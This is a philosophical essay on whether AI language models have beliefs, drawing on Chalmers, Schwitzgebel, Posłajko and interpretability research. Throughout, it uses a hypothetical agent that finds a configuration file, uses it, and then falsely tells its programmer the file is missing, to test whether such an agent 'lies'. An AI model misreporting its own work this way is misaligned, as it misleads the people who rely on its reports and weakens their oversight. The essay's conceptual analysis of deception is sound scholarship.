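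A state inside a model can have a complete claim as its content without being a belief, because different attitudes can share the same content. Chalmers stresses in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that these attitudes play very different roles in explaining action. If we find "it is hot outside" in a model's activity, we still don't know which attitude the model has, if any. The model may also be representing what someone else believes. For example, an agent that has just found a file could have an active state with the content "the programmer thinks the file is missing." In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues used probes to find representations of what other agents believe. These representations were sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and editing them could correct a model's wrong answers.

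The best reply comes from research that traces a whole chain of steps inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Activity representing Texas appeared before the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento. The model seems to have combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, which is how beliefs are supposed to lead to other beliefs. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue from such findings that models develop something functionally like the understanding that consists in seeing connections.

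The objection still seems correct that the activity stood for Texas, not for the claim that Dallas is in Texas. That claim may be present in how the model gets from Dallas to Texas rather than in any single state, but this won't satisfy a representationalist who requires a single state for each belief. For the missing file, stronger evidence would be a state that appears when the search comes back empty and persists while the agent writes the new file. If researchers reversed that state and the agent stopped writing and tried to open the old file, it would be hard to say that they had found only a concept.

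## What to say of a system that meets only some of the requirements

Even if researchers found such a state, the agent would probably resemble a human believer in only some ways. Imagine that it finds the configuration file in its folder, copies two settings from it, and then tells the programmer the file is missing. When other people on the team ask, it usually says the file is there, but sometimes denies this if they word the question differently. As far as anyone can tell, it feels nothing. Did it believe the file was there, and did it lie to the programmer?

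We could say that the agent literally believed it, or that it did so in an extended sense. We could use a new word, treat talk of the agent's beliefs as useful but not literally true, or stop talking this way. Cappelen and David Plunkett give a similar list in their introduction to *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), which they edited with Alexis Burgess. They say that someone who finds a concept defective can live with it, improve it, replace it or abandon it.

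### Calling it belief

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents have beliefs and desires on every viable interpretationist theory, and on every viable dispositionalist theory that doesn't require feelings. On many of these theories, simpler systems that produce no language also have beliefs, and on some versions of interpretationism even a thermometer seems to have them. This worries critics such as DeVita, who argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely.

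Dennett argues that we should ascribe beliefs to a system only if doing so explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or a device with a purpose. We can explain a thermometer without ascribing beliefs to it. If we know what the agent is for, we can predict that it will try to start the service, but not that it will look in a particular folder for two settings. Supposing that it believes the file with those settings is there helps us predict this.

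If the agent literally believed that its report of a missing file was false, it met one condition for lying. To have lied, it must also have intended the programmer to believe the report. An agent that gives the report only to people who might ask why it replaced the file looks more like a liar than one that copies the words "file missing" from an old log.

If we simply say that the agent believes the file is there, people will expect everything that normally comes with belief. A colleague who believed it wouldn't deny it because someone reworded the question. Schwitzgebel would call the agent an in-between case, because it fits much of the pattern for a belief but departs sharply from the rest. We treat personality traits this way. If a man talks all day at work but hides in the kitchen at parties, we describe what he does and don't insist that he either is or isn't an extravert. Whether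 the agent is lying may also be an in-between case. If so, the programmer will learn more from finding out when it gives the false report than from deciding whether it believes or lies.

### How near is near enough

Someone might admit that the agent falls short of belief in the ordinary sense, and propose loosening the concept until the agent fits. Jackson would allow this as long as the new concept is close enough to the ordinary one and serves our purposes. *A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* objects, as it does about free action, that the result is only a new word that sounds like the old one.

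Whether the objection succeeds depends on how everyday platitudes about belief fix what the word means. If they define belief, any change to them changes the word's meaning. If they only limit how far an account of belief may depart from them, some changes are corrections. Lewis's definition already allows some exceptions, because a state has to fit only most of the platitudes. A state that misses a few is therefore a belief in the old sense, without any revision. The objection applies only when a state misses too many platitudes to meet Lewis's definition.

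One way to tell a revised concept from one that only shares its name is to see what people can still infer from the word. People don't infer from a table's legs that it can walk. But when they say that an aeroplane flies, nearly everything they care about in a bird's flight still applies. The aeroplane can cross a river without a bridge, and it falls if something goes badly wrong, though it doesn't flap its wings.

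*Three frameworks for AI mentality* discusses the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's related remark that whether a computer can think is no more interesting than whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, a difference that doesn't matter to anyone studying how fluids move. Shevlin largely agrees, but points out that someone who asks whether their AI companion understands them won't be satisfied by a technical report on how it works.

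When people learn that a colleague believes a file is in a folder, they expect her to act on the belief, to say the same to others if she is sincere, and to give it up if she finds the folder empty. They also blame her if she tells them the opposite. We can still draw all these inferences if we stop requiring beliefs to be separate items in the head, so the revised concept is close enough to the ordinary one. If we stop requiring a belief to make any difference to what the believer says or does, we lose nearly all of them, and the new concept shares only the name "belief". The requirement of consciousness is harder to classify, because without it we can still predict what the agent will do, but it's less clear that we can reasonably resent the agent.

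A determined defender of belief could drop one requirement after another as each turned out to be false. If scientists rejected Fodor's language of thought, for example, the defender could say that beliefs exist anyway and were never sentences. Posłajko discusses this worry, which the philosopher Hensel raised about his work, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*. Posłajko answers that we should keep whatever made us care whether beliefs exist. He thinks philosophers of mind care because a belief is supposed to be a single state that both has content and causes behaviour. Someone could still use the word "belief" for something that lacks this combination, but the argument wasn't about that.

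A loosened concept of belief may be close enough to the ordinary one for some purposes but not for others. A programmer deciding whether to trust the agent's reports can say, in an extended sense, that it believed the file was there and lied about it. If she then demands an apology, she is relying on parts of the ordinary concept that the extended sense may leave out.

### Belief with an asterisk

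Schwitzgebel expects people to want a convenient way of talking about AI systems long before they agree on whether any of them are conscious. He therefore introduces the word "belief*". A system has a belief* if it has the behavioural dispositions of a believer, along with dispositions to enter inner states that we can describe through their connections with behaviour. It need not have any experience. A language model believes* that the file is there if, roughly:

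- It consistently says so when someone asks.
- It often says so when this bears on something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies it, denies what plainly follows from it, or claims not to know.
- It combines it with its other beliefs* to draw obvious conclusions, when these matter to what it is about to write.
- All this stays fairly stable until new evidence comes in.

These conditions are deliberately loose. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought models of that time had no stable belief* about such facts, though they did well enough on common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France. Those models are now old, and he expected rapid change.

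He also imagines a robot that helps nurses. Someone moves the pills from their usual drawer while the robot is out of the room. When the pills are due, it goes to that drawer, finds nothing, says that the pills are supposed to be there and asks whether anyone has moved them. It would be natural to explain this by saying the robot believed the pills were in the drawer. Psychologists use the same kind of test with children, and we could try it on the agent by moving the file while it was busy with something else.

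Schwitzgebel also adds asterisks to "say" and "tell", so the agent could presumably lie*. It would believe* that the file is there and say* that it isn't, to give the programmer a false belief. That belief needs no asterisk because the programmer is human. From this she can predict that the agent will mislead the next person in the same position, but she can't conclude that it felt sly or that it wronged her as a lying colleague would have.

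Jackson has no grounds for complaint while the asterisk is in place, because Schwitzgebel has openly labelled his word as new. But Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk, which is hard to pronounce, until the new use seems literal and asking whether robots "really believe" sounds like a philosopher's quibble. He is predicting that the word will change its meaning, and doesn't claim that robots believe things in today's sense. During the change, people could easily show that an agent believes* something and then conclude that it believes it in today's sense. Afterwards, anyone analysing the ordinary concept of belief would be analysing a different concept from today's.

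### Quasi-belief

Chalmers says a system has a quasi-belief that the file is there if we can interpret its behaviour, using a suitable method, as that of something that believes this. An interpretationist would define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is defining only quasi-belief, so people who think belief requires an inner sentence, a living body or a conscious mind can all accept his definition. Schwitzgebel's word is for cases where we are unsure about consciousness, while Chalmers's applies to any system that can be interpreted this way, whether or not it meets the other requirements for belief.

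The prefix "quasi-" can mislead people who are used to hearing it as "fake". They may not notice that nobody has given the argument needed to get from "the agent has quasi-beliefs" to "the agent has only quasi-beliefs". In the abstract of a May 2026 lecture, Chalmers describes language models as "at least quasi-agents", which leaves open whether they are more. Heddy has quasi-beliefs too, since her neighbours interpret her easily.

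Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that quasi-states are too easy to have. ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that turned users' remarks into questions, could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about its users. Yet Congdon feels that ELIZA and a language model differ in more than degree. Chalmers could reply that the interpretation soon fails, because ELIZA did nothing a curious person would do except ask questions. Still, we learn very little from the fact that a system has some quasi-beliefs unless we also know how many it has, on how many subjects, and how well they fit together.

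Congdon also thinks that philosophers must eventually find out whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. An engineer who only wants to know which folder the agent will open next never has to answer that question, but we have to answer it to judge whether the agent lied. The agent quasi-lied if we can interpret it as believing that the file was there and meaning to mislead, but this doesn't settle our original question of whether a quasi-lie is a lie.

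### Make-believe

We could instead keep the old word without claiming that it literally applies. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains our dealings with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. Readers can work out what Sherlock Holmes will do next from what he believes, without thinking that Holmes exists. On this view, only the agent's fictional character lied about the file.

Shevlin doubts that people can keep up the pretence. Novels aren't written to persuade readers that Holmes is real, but companies often design companion chatbots to speak in the first person, use emotional language and build a relationship. Users would have to keep suppressing reactions the product is meant to provoke. In a survey he cites of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious or sentient.

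The agent's false report also has effects outside the story. Readers lose nothing when Holmes deceives a suspect, but the programmer may spend hours rebuilding settings that were on the disk all along. She needs to know what in the actual system led to the false report and whether it will happen again. If she learns that the system had found the file and still produced a report that kept her away from it, she has learned something about the agent that is true outside the fiction.

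### Beliefs that exist without being real

Posłajko's own view sounds like make-believe, but he thinks Heddy's neighbours are saying something literally true when they say that she believes a hurricane is coming. In his view, beliefs exist but are not real in a further sense, because believers don't form a natural kind. He counts predators as a natural kind because they apparently share many features besides hunting, but not valves, because there is little to say about valves in general beyond what the word means. He compares believers to heads of state. Heads of state exist, and diplomats need the category to get the protocol right, but some only perform ceremonies while others are nearly dictators, so we can't infer much about someone from the title.

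His main reason is that very little follows from a belief on its own. In an example he takes from Crispin Wright, someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to swim or may gladly plunge in, depending on what she likes. This is true, but the neighbours have always predicted what Heddy will do from her beliefs and desires together. Posłajko could reply that the rules linking beliefs and desires to action are part of what we mean by "belief" and therefore can't surprise anyone. But some findings about belief are surprising. For example, people can keep a belief after losing the evidence for it. If beliefs in general resist correction like this, believers are less like valves than he thinks.

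Posłajko thinks ordinary speakers are wrong to assume that beliefs are inner causes but right to apply the word on the basis of outward signs, so he would revise the concept rather than eliminate it. Mölder (2026) replies in *Belief: Minimal Non-Realism and the Constitutive Role of Interpretation* that someone can be an anti-realist about belief without revising the folk concept. Curry argues in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)* that if social practices make beliefs exist, they also make them real by Posłajko's own definition. Posłajko answers that a description such as "head of state" can be true of many people without supporting any interesting generalisations about them.

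Schwitzgebel thinks the disagreement is small, since on his reading the ordinary concept of belief doesn't commit speakers to inner causes. He also regards everyday categories such as belief as real enough, even when they are not natural kinds. And if usage alone determines what belief is, he says, anti-realists should welcome extending the word to AI systems wherever that is useful.

Posłajko's book mentions artificial systems only in passing, so it is hard to say whether he would agree. If he did, the agent could believe that the file was there and lie about it in the same sense as a human. But he denies that beliefs cause behaviour, so on his view neither a human liar's belief nor the agent's would help produce the false statement. That is a lot to give up, because we object to lies in large part because the liar knew better and that knowledge influenced what they said.

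### Dropping the talk

Many researchers would rather not speak of a model's beliefs at all. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often their colleagues describe systems in human terms. The method takes a sentence about a model, hides the word for the model, and has a small language model compute how likely various pronouns are in its place:

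score = log [P("he" or "she") / P("it")]

If the human pronouns have a combined probability of 0.3 and "it" has a probability of 0.2, the score is the logarithm of 1.5, which is above zero, so the sentence counts as human-like. Among computer science abstracts about language models, the share with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. The score measures phrasing and can't show what researchers think, since they may write that a model "knows" something without meaning it literally.

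Ibrahim and Cheng worry more about the assumptions behind the phrasing. If we call a model sycophantic, we may try to correct it as we would a person, with prompts about standing up for itself. If we say it deceived someone, we may assume it intended to, and treat its behavior in one context as a lasting trait. They recommend that researchers also examine the training data and how later training changed what the model tends to produce. This is good advice for our agent, which may have learned the false report from records in which engineers wrote "file missing" just to close a ticket.

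They would keep human-like descriptions, which they consider natural and often fruitful, but want researchers to use other approaches as well. One could give this advice even if models did have beliefs, just as a doctor might advise colleagues to talk less about a patient's character and more about her blood pressure.

Denying that models have beliefs is a stronger claim, and it differs from eliminativism. Someone who denies beliefs only to machines usually thinks the folk theory is true of humans, and takes from it a requirement that machines fail to meet. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue this way about intentions in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They hold that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have intentions of the right kind. If so, the agent misled the programmer only in the way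 a faulty fuel gauge misleads a driver. It can't have lied, whatever information it had, because it never stated that the file was missing.

Neither side can simply use the other's arguments. If Rosenberg's argument about brain cells works, Heddy has no beliefs either. Anyone who denies that the agent has beliefs because it lacks something human believers have assumes that humans have beliefs.

The usual objection to dropping talk of belief is that it is too useful. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that novel reference, in which a model uses a new name to refer to something, is easier to explain by the model's beliefs, desires and intentions than by the details of how the model runs. Interpretationists go further and take the success of such explanations as direct evidence that the model has these states. Saying that the agent "believes that the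 file is there" replaces a long list of predictions, such as that it will open the file if it needs another setting, won't search other folders, and will notice if someone deletes the file. The list also covers situations that nobody has thought of yet. A complete record of the numbers inside the network would determine all of this behaviour, but the programmer couldn't work out any of it from the record in time to be useful.

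This is a strong reason to keep some such way of talking, but it isn't yet a reason to think the talk is literally true. Someone who treats it as make-believe can accept every prediction, and so can someone who says "quasi-belief". Short descriptions also lose detail. Anyone who hears that the agent believes something will probably expect it to give the same answer however they phrase the question, but this agent sometimes won't.

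A programmer who gives up the word "belief" can't say that the agent lied. She can say that it reported the file missing after finding it, that it had used the file in the meantime, and that it gives this report mainly to people who would otherwise look. That may be all she needs to decide whether to switch it off. But each such fact she adds brings her closer to describing deceit without using the word. Shevlin suggests that whether an AI system has deliberately deceived someone will depend less on the metaphysics of mind than on whether we consistently apply to it the standards we use to interpret one another. Lawyers and judges often work this way, settling on criteria they can apply while philosophers still disagree about free will. By the standards we apply to people, the agent might be a liar if it regularly sent people away from the right folder, but not if it gave one strange reply.
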